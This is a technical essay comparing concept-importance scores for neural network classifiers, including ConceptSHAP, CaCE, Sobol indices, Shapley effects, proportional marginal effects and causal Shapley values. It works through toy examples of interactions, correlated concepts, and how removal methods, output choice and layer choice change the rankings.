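ConceptSHAP is also a partial effect, but it does not have to lie between the other two, because parts of a completeness score can be negative even when the concepts are independent. Suppose a network answers "chair" if it finds at least two of legs, a seat and a back, each independently present in half of the images. Knowing whether one part is present lets someone predict the answer correctly 75% of the time, for a completeness of 0.5. Knowing about a second part doesn't improve on this, because half of the time only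 one of the two is present and the answer depends on the third. Knowing about all three gives a completeness of 1. A part therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first, nothing if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third, so its ConceptSHAP is 1/3, which is less than the 0.5 it adds either on its own or when the other two are already known.

### Scores for pairs of concepts

A single number per concept cannot show which concepts work together. For example, suppose a house has two lamps and four switches, A, B, C and D, and the output is the number of lamps that are on. A and B control one lamp, and C and D control the other, with each pair working like the switches on the staircase. In a second house, A is paired with C and B with D. Every switch has the same scores in both houses: a CaCE of 0, a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1/2, a Shapley effect of 1/4 and a ConceptSHAP of 1/4.

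The simplest way to study a pair is to compare four versions of the same image:

K = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

K is the amount by which adding B changes the effect of A. Gao and Zhao note that researchers in causal inference commonly use this comparison to measure interactions. Goyal and colleagues define CaCE for one concept at a time, but a generator that could control both concepts could also produce the four images. K could then be averaged over a dataset, as D is.

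With more than two concepts, K can depend on which others are present. The Shapley–Owen index, which Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, adapted to explained variance, averages over the possibilities:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 2)! / (m − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

Here v is the value function, m is the number of concepts, and the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket is the same comparison as K, but with the concepts in S already present. According to *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024), a positive value means the two inputs are worth more together than separately, and a negative value means they are worth less together.

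The two-concept models show that the index depends on the value function. For comparison, they include A OR B, which outputs 1 if at least one concept is present.

| Model | Index from the output (K) | Index from explained variance | Index from completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A OR B | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A XOR B | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Of the output, explained variance and completeness, only the output distinguishes AND from OR. A concept changes the output of an AND model only when the other concept is present, and that of an OR model only when the other is absent. Explained variance gives both models the same index because it squares the interaction, which removes its sign. Grabisch and Labreuche identify this squaring as the main difference between Sobol indices and interaction indices. Completeness gives the highest score to all three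 models with an interaction, because neither concept alone improves on the best constant guess in any of them.

An index for a pair is an average, so positive and negative interactions can cancel in it, as effects can in CaCE. In the chair network, legs and a seat have an interaction in completeness of −0.5 if the back is unknown and +0.5 if it is known, so their Shapley–Owen index is 0. The version based on explained variance gives 1/8 because squaring prevents the interaction among all three parts from cancelling.

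Reporting pairs also makes an explanation longer, since 25 concepts form 300 pairs. It is not always clear how to compare a pair with a single concept. Grabisch and Labreuche raise this problem for interaction indices based on the output, where it is unclear what it means for one concept to score twice as high as a pair.

A quick way to check whether pairs are worth examining is to add up the total indices of all the concepts. In this sum, a main effect counts once, an interaction between two concepts counts twice, and so on. Statisticians call the sum the mean dimension, and it is 1 for the zebra model, 4/3 for AND and 2 for XOR. Owen describes a function with 500 inputs whose mean dimension is about 1.005, so almost all of its variance comes from inputs acting separately.

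CRAFT already computes the total indices, so this check requires no further runs of the network. Fel and colleagues count the ability to study interactions as an advantage of Sobol indices, but ranking concepts by total index alone does not use it. Estimating the first-order indices as well would take few extra runs and show which concepts act mainly in combination with others.

### Should concepts share an interaction equally?

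The argument for splitting interaction effects equally among the inputs involved starts from the need for scores that sum to the total. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that neither first-order nor total Sobol indices do this unless the model is additive. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* adds that when inputs interact or are correlated, even both indices together can fail to describe an input's importance properly.

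If the scores must add up, an equal split is the natural choice for AND and XOR. Swapping A and B leaves these models unchanged, so any other split would need a reason from outside the model. More generally, an interaction requires all of its concepts, so there seems to be no reason to credit one more than the others. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) calls this the "equitable principle". The other Shapley axioms then extend the rule to models where the concepts are not interchangeable.

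But one could also argue that each concept deserves full credit for an interaction that requires all of them. Gao and Zhao represent explained variance as a Venn diagram, with a circle for each input and interactions where the circles overlap. An input's total index is the area of its whole circle. Each overlap counts in full for every input involved, so the total indices can add up to more than the area the circles cover. Gao and Zhao also justify the total index axiomatically, so having axioms does not by itself favour the Shapley value.

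Equal sharing can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, and flipping any one of them always turns it on or off. Yeh and colleagues use this kind of model to show that a set of concepts can have a completeness of 0 until the last one is added. If the lamp accounts for 80% of the variance in a room's brightness and a separate dimmer accounts for the other 20%, each switch has a Shapley effect of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the dimmer. The total index is 0.80 for each switch and 0.20 for the dimmer. The Shapley effects therefore give the wrong order for someone who wants to know which single control could change the brightness most. Owen similarly describes the total index as a limit on the damage an adversary could do by controlling an input.

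Proportional marginal effects, which Cho and Joseph build on, also give scores that add up, but they use a proportional rule from game theory instead of equal sharing. With two inputs, the rule divides the whole variance in proportion to their total indices. For the winter road, this gives 0.66 to snow and 0.34 to the road, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 for Shapley effects, which use equal sharing. When two independent concepts interact, the proportional rule always gives the weaker one at least as much as equal sharing does. This is not a reason to reject the method, which researchers developed mainly to deal with correlated inputs, but it shows that a proportional rule is no more neutral than an equal one.

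The size of the interaction also depends on what a picture is compared with. Take a picture of a snowy road, for which the network's output is 1. If we compare it with a picture that has neither concept, a road or snow alone adds nothing, so the entire output is an interaction, and splitting it equally gives each concept 0.5. If we compare it with the average picture, whose output is 0.005, knowing that there is snow raises the expected output to 0.5, while knowing that there is a road raises it only to 0.01. Most of snow's contribution now counts as its own effect, and after an equal split of the remaining interaction, snow gets 0.74 and the road 0.25. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first calculation the baseline decomposition and the second the marginal decomposition.

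## What happens when concepts are correlated or cause one another?

In the earlier models, wheels and frames varied independently, but concepts in real photographs rarely do. Cars often appear on roads, and old faces often have grey hair. The scores depend on how such concepts occur together, and some also depend on why. Two small cases show this, one in which a concept has an exact copy and one in which a concept causes another.

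### A concept and its copy

Suppose half of the photographs in a collection come from one website, which adds both a logo and a border to every picture. No other photograph has either, so the logo and the border are perfectly correlated in these data. A classifier outputs 1 if it detects the logo and 0 if it doesn't, and the border has no effect on its output.

Erasing the logo changes the output from 1 to 0, while erasing the border doesn't change it, so CaCE is 1 for the logo and 0 for the border. CRAFT's masks weaken the two concepts independently, so all the variation in the output comes from the logo. The logo's Sobol index is therefore 1 and the border's is 0.

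ConceptSHAP gives each of the two concepts 1/2, the average of its credit over both orders of adding them. Either concept is enough to recover every label, so whichever is added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Shapley effects also give each concept 1/2 if we calculate them under the joint distribution, which contains only the combinations of concepts that occur in the data.

Under the joint distribution, either concept alone explains all the variance, so both first-order Sobol indices are 1, but neither explains any variance that the other doesn't, so both total indices are 0. If the concepts were independent, total indices of 0 would mean that neither had any effect.

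The two methods that distinguish the logo from the border rely on pictures or activations that the data don't contain. CaCE needs a photograph with a border and no logo, but the collection used to train its generator has none. The masks need a separate vector for each concept. If the logo and the border always appear together at the same strength, one vector for the pair reproduces the activations equally well, so CRAFT would probably find a single concept, which someone might name "border".

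Most correlations are weaker than this. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* derives the Shapley effects for the same model when its two inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. They are 1 − ρ²/2 for the input that the model uses and ρ²/2 for the other, or about 0.60 and 0.40 at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the unused input has a first-order index of 0.81 and a total index of 0, and the used input's total index falls to 0.19. When inputs are independent, an input's first-order index can't exceed its total index, so one that does is a sign of dependence.

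### Direct and total effects

Suppose a portrait classifier outputs 1 for grey hair and 0 for any other colour. Half of the people are old. Of the old people, 80% have grey hair, compared with 20% of the young people. Age affects the output only by turning hair grey.

If we make everyone old but keep their hair colour fixed, the output doesn't change, so the direct effect of age is zero. If we let hair colour respond, the average output is 0.8 when everyone is old and 0.2 when everyone is young, so the total effect is 0.6. It would be 1 if age completely determined hair colour. Hair colour is a mediator, a concept that passes on the effect of another, and the part of the effect that goes through it is the indirect effect.

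The same correlation could come from a confounder instead. For example, the collection might combine two archives, one of which has more old people and more people who dye their hair grey. If that were the only reason for the correlation, making someone older would not change their hair, and the total effect of age would also be zero.

| Measure | Logo | Border | Age | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
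| CaCE, other concepts fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CaCE, other concepts free to respond | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sobol index from masks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shapley effect, joint distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| First-order Sobol index, joint distribution | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index, joint distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

For ConceptSHAP, guessing hair colour from age is right 80% of the time, so age alone has a completeness of 0.6. Age gets credit of 0.6 if it is added first and none if it is added second. This score and the three below it depend only on how often the concepts and the output occur together, so they would be the same if the correlation came from the two archives.

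It is unclear whether CaCE is meant to measure a concept's total effect or only its direct effect. Read literally, Goyal and colleagues' formula gives the total effect, because the intervention do(C = 1) fixes only C. But they assume that the other concepts keep their values, and their generator changes one label at a time. Both suggest the direct effect. The difference doesn't matter for the coloured bars, since colour and orientation don't cause each other.

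Later methods differ in which effect they measure. OCCAM removes a single object, which comes close to measuring a direct effect. Asking a diffusion model to make someone look older may change the hair, the skin or both, so the result can lie anywhere between the direct and total effects. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) lists several generators built around a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In such a generator, intervening on one concept also changes whatever depends on it, so the result is the total effect if the graph is right.

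Whether to measure the direct or the total effect depends on the question. A developer needs the direct effect to find out whether a hiring model responds to age itself, while an applicant who wants to know how their score will change as they get older needs the total effect.

In some cases, the total effect is zero but holding a mediator fixed reveals an effect. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is a man, and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would still reject her if she were a man, because it would then check her score, or if only her credit were better, because it would never check. Yet her credit played no part in the actual decision.

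Their solution is to change Alice's gender while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. She then gets the loan, which identifies gender as the cause. Because it is often unclear which facts to hold fixed, their score averages over many choices. Alice's credit ranked above her gender when they held nothing fixed, but holding mediators at their actual values reversed the order. The method needs a trained causal model that can simulate these counterfactuals.

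### Why the variance no longer splits

Sobol indices are shares of variance only because the parts of the decomposition are uncorrelated. Owen and Prieur show how this fails when inputs are correlated, using a model that adds two inputs. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. When X₁ is one unit higher, the expected output is 1.5 units higher, because X₂ is on average half a unit higher too. The main effects are therefore 1.5X₁ and 1.5X₂, which sum to 1.5 times the output. The decomposition then needs an interaction term of −0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ to get back to X₁ + X₂, although the inputs don't interact in the model.

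The variances of these three parts are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75. They add up to 5.25, but the variance of the output is 3, so dividing each of them by 3 would not give shares of the output's variance.

Statisticians have proposed other decompositions for dependent inputs, in which each interaction is uncorrelated with the main effects it contains. Owen and Prieur object that the resulting importance scores can be negative, so an input that the model ignores, which scores zero, can rank above one that it uses. They also object that these decompositions require every combination of values to be possible, and fail even for correlated normal variables.

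Missing combinations are a problem for estimation too. If two concepts never appear together, neither can change in an image that has the other, so the Jansen estimator would have nothing to compare under the joint distribution. CRAFT avoids this by using independent masks.

### Shapley effects and their proportional rivals

Song, Nelson and Staum recommended Shapley effects for dependent inputs in 2016, and Owen and Prieur then made the theoretical case for them. Knowing one more concept never reduces the explained variance, so a Shapley effect can't be negative. The effects also add up to 1 under any joint distribution, even if some combinations of concepts never occur.

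With two concepts, the Shapley effect is still the average of the first-order and total indices, as with independent concepts, so the border gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and age (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18. With more concepts, the Shapley effect can fall outside the range between the two indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* gives the example X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated and all inputs have variance 1. For correlations between about 0.65 and 0.77, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both its Sobol indices.

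Owen and Prieur think equal credit for copies is reasonable. Their example is f = 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. The two inputs have equal Shapley effects because either one alone determines f, even though x₁ seems far more important.

This argument is less convincing when the model doesn't use one of the inputs at all. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) discusses this result under the name "Shapley's joke". Cho and Joseph point out that if a model has p perfectly correlated inputs, each gets a share of 1/p, however few of them the model uses. An analyst could therefore make an important concept look trivial by adding enough copies of it to the concept set.

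To prevent this, Herin and colleagues developed proportional marginal effects (PME), the proportional alternative to equal sharing described earlier. Age has a total index of 0 because hair colour already determines the output, so age gets a PME of 0 and grey hair gets 1. Herin and colleagues prove that an input that isn't needed to compute the output always gets a PME of 0, however strongly it correlates with the others, as long as no input is an exact function of the rest.

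The method also treats weak inputs differently. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, and x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₃ is about 0.20, while its PME is 0.0000005. Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. An input with a PME of zero and a positive Shapley effect does not itself affect the model's output, but it carries information about inputs that do.

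PME does not solve the case of the logo and the border, because the two are exact copies and so violate the condition in the proof. Cho and Joseph note that the copies still share the credit equally. The unused concept would therefore get half the credit at a correlation of 1, but none at 0.999. With a finite number of images, an analyst could hardly tell these two correlations apart, so I would not rely much on the PME of near-copies.

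In October 2026, Cho and Joseph proposed proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) to address two practical limits of PME. PME assumes that the inputs fully determine the output, and it has to evaluate every subset of them. PRIME first screens the inputs by adding those that clearly improve predictions of the output, then dropping any whose removal makes no clear difference. It then calculates PME for the remaining inputs and assigns the others zero importance. This could suit concepts, because a list of concepts seldom determines a network's output completely, and what it leaves out behaves like noise.

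In one test, five of ten inputs affected the output, and each of the other five had a correlation of about 0.9 with one of them. With 100 data points, PRIME usually gave the unused inputs zero importance. Its average error was 0.10, compared with 0.75 for a version of PME adjusted for noise, and it typically evaluated 32 subsets instead of 1,024. When inputs are exact copies, the screening keeps one and gives it all the credit, but the data can't show whether the model uses that one. PRIME also handles only continuous outputs, so it could explain a network's score for a class but not the label.

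### Is credit for an unused concept an error?

Researchers have argued over the same problem in explanations of single predictions. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between one output and the average output among a model's inputs. To value a set S of inputs, it has to decide what to do with the inputs outside S. There are two main options:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

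interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the inputs in S. The conditional version averages over cases that share those values. The interventional version inserts those values into the model and draws the other inputs independently of those in S.

The output for a photograph with both the logo and the border is 1. The average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two concepts. The conditional version gives each concept 0.25, because knowing that the border is present raises the expected output to 1. The interventional version gives the logo 0.5 and the border 0.

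Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use essentially this example to argue that the conditional version is wrong. A model's inputs cause its output, and anyone can change one input and run the model again, however the corresponding features are related in the world. To explain the model, one should therefore ask what happens when an input changes and the others don't change in response, which requires no further causal knowledge. They also explain that the Shapley axioms don't prevent this error, because under the conditional version the border adds to the value function even though it never affects f, so the dummy condition doesn't give it zero.

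One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional one creates combinations unlike the training data, such as a border without a logo. A model may behave oddly on such inputs, so an explanation based on them may tell us little about how it handles the inputs it will receive in use. It is also debatable whether outputs on such inputs should count as part of the model's behaviour. A second classifier that used only the border would give the same output as the first on every photograph in the collection. If all future photographs come from the same sources, it is hard to see why the two classifiers should get different explanations.

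In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) add that interventional values ignore indirect effects. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Interventional values explain both predictions the same way, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and mild for winter. People usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and here that depends on the season.

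Both sides are right about different questions. If a score is supposed to show what a network uses, credit for the border is an error that could lead a developer to remove every border to no effect. The credit is informative if the question is what the output reveals. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a bank's decisions reveal applicants' gender, even if gender was never an input. But conditional credit isn't evidence of an indirect effect, because it is the same whether age turns hair grey or the two merely occur together in the archive that supplied the data.

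The concept scores fall on both sides of this dispute. ConceptSHAP with a retrained r resembles conditional SHAP, since it measures what someone could infer from the concepts. Interventional SHAP breaks the dependencies between the inputs it sets and the remaining inputs, but keeps those among the remaining inputs (*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, 2023). CRAFT's masks are also interventional, but they break both kinds of dependency.

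### Interventions inside a Shapley value

Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values replace observation with intervention in the world instead of only in the model:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Setting someone's age now changes their expected hair colour if age causes grey hair, but not if the correlation comes from a common cause. For an old person with grey hair, the output is 1, again 0.5 above the average. When age causes grey hair, setting age first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, and setting hair colour then adds the remaining 0.2. If hair colour is set first, it adds 0.5 and age adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.15 for age and 0.35 for hair colour.

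Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues, average over only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Age then gets 0.3 and hair 0.2. The original version uses conditional expectations, but one can also combine the restricted orders with interventions.

| Shapley value | Age, if it causes grey hair | Hair, if age causes grey hair | Age, if there is a common cause | Hair, if there is a common cause |
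|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Causal | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the two causal versions give age some credit when it has an indirect effect and none when it doesn't. The choice between them depends partly on how people assign credit or blame. Heskes and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to assign it to the root cause of a chain of events, which favours the asymmetric version. However, in that version an arrow in the causal graph can change the scores even if the effect it represents has zero strength. In the staircase lamp, each switch normally gets 1/4 when the lamp is on. If someone draws an arrow from the lower switch to the upper one, the lower switch gets 0 and the upper one gets 1/2, although the lamp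 works as before.

Asymmetric Shapley values require at least a partial causal order. Causal Shapley values can also use a partial order, but the analyst must then decide whether concepts with no known order influence each other or share a cause, because the two assumptions give different scores. Heskes and colleagues' mathematical analysis of four two-variable models shows that the method responds correctly to the causal graph it is given, but it doesn't test whether analysts will supply the right graph.

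The do-SHAP method uses the same kind of intervention but requires the full causal graph. Parafita and colleagues use salaries to illustrate why the graph is needed. Education affects seniority, so an interventional explanation that leaves seniority unchanged misses part of education's effect. A conditional explanation includes too much, because it also changes the person's expected age, even though education does not affect age.

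The original do-SHAP was hard to use because, for each set of variables, the analyst had to derive a formula that expressed the effect of the intervention in terms of observed data, then train models for its terms. With n variables, there can be up to 2ⁿ sets. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model, which learns how each variable depends on its direct causes and on random noise. To value a set, they fix its variables, simulate the others in causal order and average the output. This gives the right answer only if the observed data and the causal graph together determine the effect of the intervention. Hidden common causes can prevent this.

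They also avoid some calculations. If age affects the output only through hair colour, setting age makes no difference once hair colour is fixed, so the set containing both has the same value as hair colour alone. In tests on random graphs, a program that detected such cases was about ten times as fast as one that evaluated every set, and twice as fast as one that only stored repeated results. The gain was smaller in a test with 100 variables, where the time fell from 26 minutes to 21.

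To check accuracy, Parafita and colleagues generated data from a known causal model 30 times and compared the estimates with the true do-SHAP values. Estimates from flexible causal models were close to the true values, while those from a linear model that fitted the data poorly were less accurate. All the models had the correct causal graph. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to errors in the graph. For concepts in photographs, where nobody has a complete list of causes, this seems a more serious problem than poor fit.

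The Causal Attribution Score (CAS), which Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, introduced in August, asks the analyst to declare a few concepts that someone could act on, with a starting value and a target value for each. The value of a set is the expected outcome, for a given kind of case, if someone moves the concepts in that set to their targets and leaves the others at their starting values. CAS takes the Shapley values φ of these concepts and turns their sizes into shares:

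CASⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σ|φₖ|

The shares add up to 1 for each case. A signed version keeps the direction of each effect, so a reader can see when two actions work against each other. Georgiades and Varnava also offer two global scores. One averages the shares over all cases, and the other gives more weight to cases with larger effects. A concept that has a very large effect for only a few people can therefore rank low on the first score and high on the second.

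CAS explains a real outcome, such as how long someone stays unemployed, rather than a model's output, so it needs the usual assumptions for estimating effects from data. Within each kind of case, no hidden factor can influence both the actions and the outcome, and every combination of actions must occur. The logo and the border would fail the second requirement. To apply the same score to a network, a researcher could create the missing combinations by editing images, as for CaCE.

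Georgiades and Varnava tested CAS in eight simulations, each with 2,200 cases, three possible actions and known effects. Its average error in the shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a simpler method that measured each action's effect separately and converted the effects into shares. The advantage of CAS grew with stronger interactions and disappeared when there were none, as expected from its definition. CAS identified the most important action in 80% of cases and the simpler method in 78%, so anyone who only wants to know the top concept would gain little from using CAS.

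They also analysed two real datasets, on retirement savings and on bonuses for finding a new job, but used a variant of the score that measures how much each variable helps explain why an effect is larger for some people than for others. In the job data, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed and 2nd for explaining differences in the effect of the bonus, so a variable's importance can differ between the two tasks. The true effects in these data are unknown, so the analysis can't show that the ranking is correct.

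## Which choices, apart from the model, change the scores?

Two analysts who apply the same method to the same network can still rank its concepts differently, because they may score different outputs, remove concepts in different ways, list different concepts or read them at different layers. Each of these choices can reverse a ranking. Random sampling also adds noise to the scores.

### Accuracy, probability or logit

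A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers usually apply CRAFT to the logit of one class, CaCE to a probability or a label, and ConceptSHAP to accuracy.

Suppose a network has only two classes, beagle and English foxhound. For one photograph, the logits are 6 for beagle and 3 for foxhound, so the probability of a beagle is 0.95. The three-coloured coat adds 3 to both logits, while the short legs add 1 to the beagle logit and subtract 1 from the foxhound logit.

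| Concept removed | Fall in beagle logit | Fall in beagle probability | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 3 | 0 | No |
| Short legs | 1 | 0.22 | No |

The coat ranks first by logit, the legs rank first by probability, and accuracy can give yet another ranking. If removing the ears lowers the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.60 in four fifths of the photographs, accuracy doesn't change. Removing the muzzle might lower that probability only from 0.55 to 0.45, and only in the remaining fifth, but accuracy would fall by 20 percentage points.

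Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied a real classifier that often confuses beagles and foxhounds. They scored ten beagle concepts by their effect on the margin, which is the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit. They used integrated gradients, which add up the derivative of the margin as the concept coefficients grow from zero to their values in the photograph. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less to the margin, while another, which favoured the foxhound, mattered much more.

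Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. When Visser and colleagues compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, a pair the classifier confuses less often, more of the same ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

The choice of output can also create interactions. Suppose two concepts each add 4 to a logit that starts at −6, so their effects on the logit are additive. With two labels and the other logit at zero, the probability is 0.002 with neither concept, 0.12 with one and 0.88 with both, which is close to a logical AND.

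### Ways of removing a concept

Suppose an engine adds 3 to the logit in every picture of a chain saw, while a blade adds 2 in half of the pictures and is absent from the rest. Setting the engine's coefficient to zero lowers the logit by 3, and setting the blade's to zero lowers it by 1 on average. The engine also ranks first under CRAFT's random masks. But if the analyst replaces each coefficient with its average over these pictures, replacing the engine's has no effect, because it is the same in every picture, whereas replacing the blade's changes the logit by 1 in every picture. Dropping the engine and retraining the mapping r on these pictures has no effect either, since r can add the missing constant back.

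Editing the photograph also requires choosing what to put where the engine was. Grass and empty space could change the output by different amounts, and the edit might weaken the network's response to the blade.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that a network need not treat zero as a neutral value for an absent concept. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They removed parts of the language model GPT-2-small, one at a time, while it completed sentences in which one named person gives something to another. They compared the increase in error under several replacements with the increase under the best constant, which they found by training.

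For the median part, replacing its value with the best constant caused 11% as much extra error as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average value, and 18% as much as using its value on another random input. Li and Janson attribute the additional error from the other replacements to misleading information, which can make the model treat the sentence as a different one or give it contradictory signals.

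The choice of replacement value also changed the rankings. The reference ranking came from replacing each part's value with its value for the same sentence with different names. The ranking from the best constant had a correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for both the average and the random input, and 0.59 for zero. The parts were attention heads and layer blocks, so these figures may not carry over to concepts, but anyone measuring the importance of concepts also has to choose a replacement value.

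### Activations the network never produces

Removing a concept can leave activations that no real input would produce. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, neither of which can be negative, and the vectors for fur and ears are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with coefficients of 1 for fur and 2 for ears has the activation (2.2, 1.6). Setting the ears coefficient to zero leaves (1, 0), which is possible.

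Visser and colleagues also tested removing a concept by subtracting everything in the original activation that lies along the concept's vector. This avoids the errors that come from rebuilding the activation from concepts. In the example, however, it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which the layer could never produce because its outputs are never negative.

Subtracting everything along a concept's vector also removes part of any overlapping concept, which can reverse the ranking. If an input contains one unit of fur, which adds 1.5 to the output, and two units of ears, which add 1 each, setting each coefficient to zero gives effects of 1.5 for fur and 2 for ears. Subtracting everything along each vector gives 3.3 for fur and 2.6 for ears.

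Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural activations are hard to avoid when intervening on a network. If natural activations fill a disc with a radius of 1, combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another can give a point as far as 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Such combinations always stay within the natural range only if the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. CRAFT's masks can have a similar effect when two concepts always have similar strengths, because a mask can nearly remove one and leave the other intact.

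They also tested three common ways of changing or rebuilding a language model's activations, and each produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that normally stay inactive.

An intervention can produce correct outputs even when it moves activations away from natural ones. On a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues compared an intervention trained only to produce the right outputs with one trained to stay close to natural activations. Both were right more than 99% of the time, but the distance from natural activations was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second.

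In a setting closer to CRAFT's, Fel and colleagues measured the distance from rebuilt activations to the nearest natural ones. For the classifier ResNet50, this distance was 0.29 with CRAFT's factorisation and 0.36 with principal component analysis, which can produce negative values that natural activations can't have. They rebuilt the activations with all the concepts present, so these distances don't include the effect of masks.

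*The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends taking replacement values from other real inputs because such values occur in the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends either these values or averages over zeros, and points out that both preserve any information that is constant across the data. This helps if that information is irrelevant to the question, but it would hide the chain saw's engine. As the disc example shows, values from real inputs can still combine in unnatural ways.

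### The other concepts on the list

Suppose a network distinguishes two equally common animals. The head is enough to identify the animal in 60% of the photographs, and the fur in the other 40%. Without either, the network can only guess. ConceptSHAP gives the head a score of 0.6 and the fur 0.4.

Now the analyst adds "eyes", which are enough in 50% of the photographs. The head is also enough in all of those, so the two concepts share the credit for them, and the scores become 0.35 for the head, 0.25 for the eyes and 0.40 for the fur. The fur is now the most important concept, although the network and the photographs are the same.

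Adding concepts to the list doesn't change a concept's CaCE as long as the edit stays the same. But if the analyst holds every other listed concept fixed, adding "eyes" changes an edit that replaces the head, because the new head must keep the original eyes.

The list of concepts also affects Sobol indices, because extracting more concepts with CRAFT can split an existing one. Suppose an engine contributes 3 to a logit and a blade contributes 2. With a linear last layer, the engine's index is 9/13, or 0.69, and the blade's is 0.31. If the factorisation splits the engine into a casing and a handle that contribute 1.5 each, their indices are 0.26 each and the blade's rises to 0.47. An analyst can therefore lower a concept's rank by dividing it into smaller parts.

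### The layer

A concept can matter at one layer and not at another. Suppose the middle layer of a network turns stripes into an "animal pattern" signal that raises the zebra output by 0.6, while grass raises it by 0.2 through a separate path to the end. Before the middle layer, removing stripes has three times the effect of removing grass. At the last layer, stripes may still be detectable, but the network has already computed the "animal pattern" signal from them. If their vector doesn't overlap with that signal's, removing them there has no effect, and grass ranks first.

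The meaning of a concept vector can also change with the layer. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite evidence from Nicolson and colleagues that vectors for the same concept are inconsistent across layers. A change in score between layers could therefore come from the vector, the network's use of the concept, or both.

Yeh and colleagues chose a layer by starting near the output and working back until they reached one that suited the user. Fel and colleagues compared four depths of ResNet50 and found that both the extracted concepts and eight importance scores generally did best near the output. But if only a linear step remains after the chosen layer, concepts can't interact in the logit, so good results there don't show that a score handles interactions well.

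CaCE avoids the choice of layer if the analyst edits the photographs themselves and runs the whole network.

### KernelSHAP and permutation sampling

An exact ConceptSHAP calculation for the 53 animal concepts would need the completeness of 2⁵³ subsets, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. KernelSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues used, estimates the scores by linear regression. Each data point is a subset S, and the regression predicts its completeness by adding up the scores of its members. The scores minimise the squared errors, weighted by

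w(S) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, |S|) × |S| × (m − |S|) ]

Here m is the number of concepts and C(m, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression must match both exactly. Its coefficients are the Shapley values if it includes every subset, and estimates of them if it uses only a sample.

For the red and green bars, orientation alone has a completeness of 1 and colour alone 0.8, and the two scores must add up to 1. The scores closest to these values under that constraint are 0.6 and 0.4, which are also the averages over the two orders.

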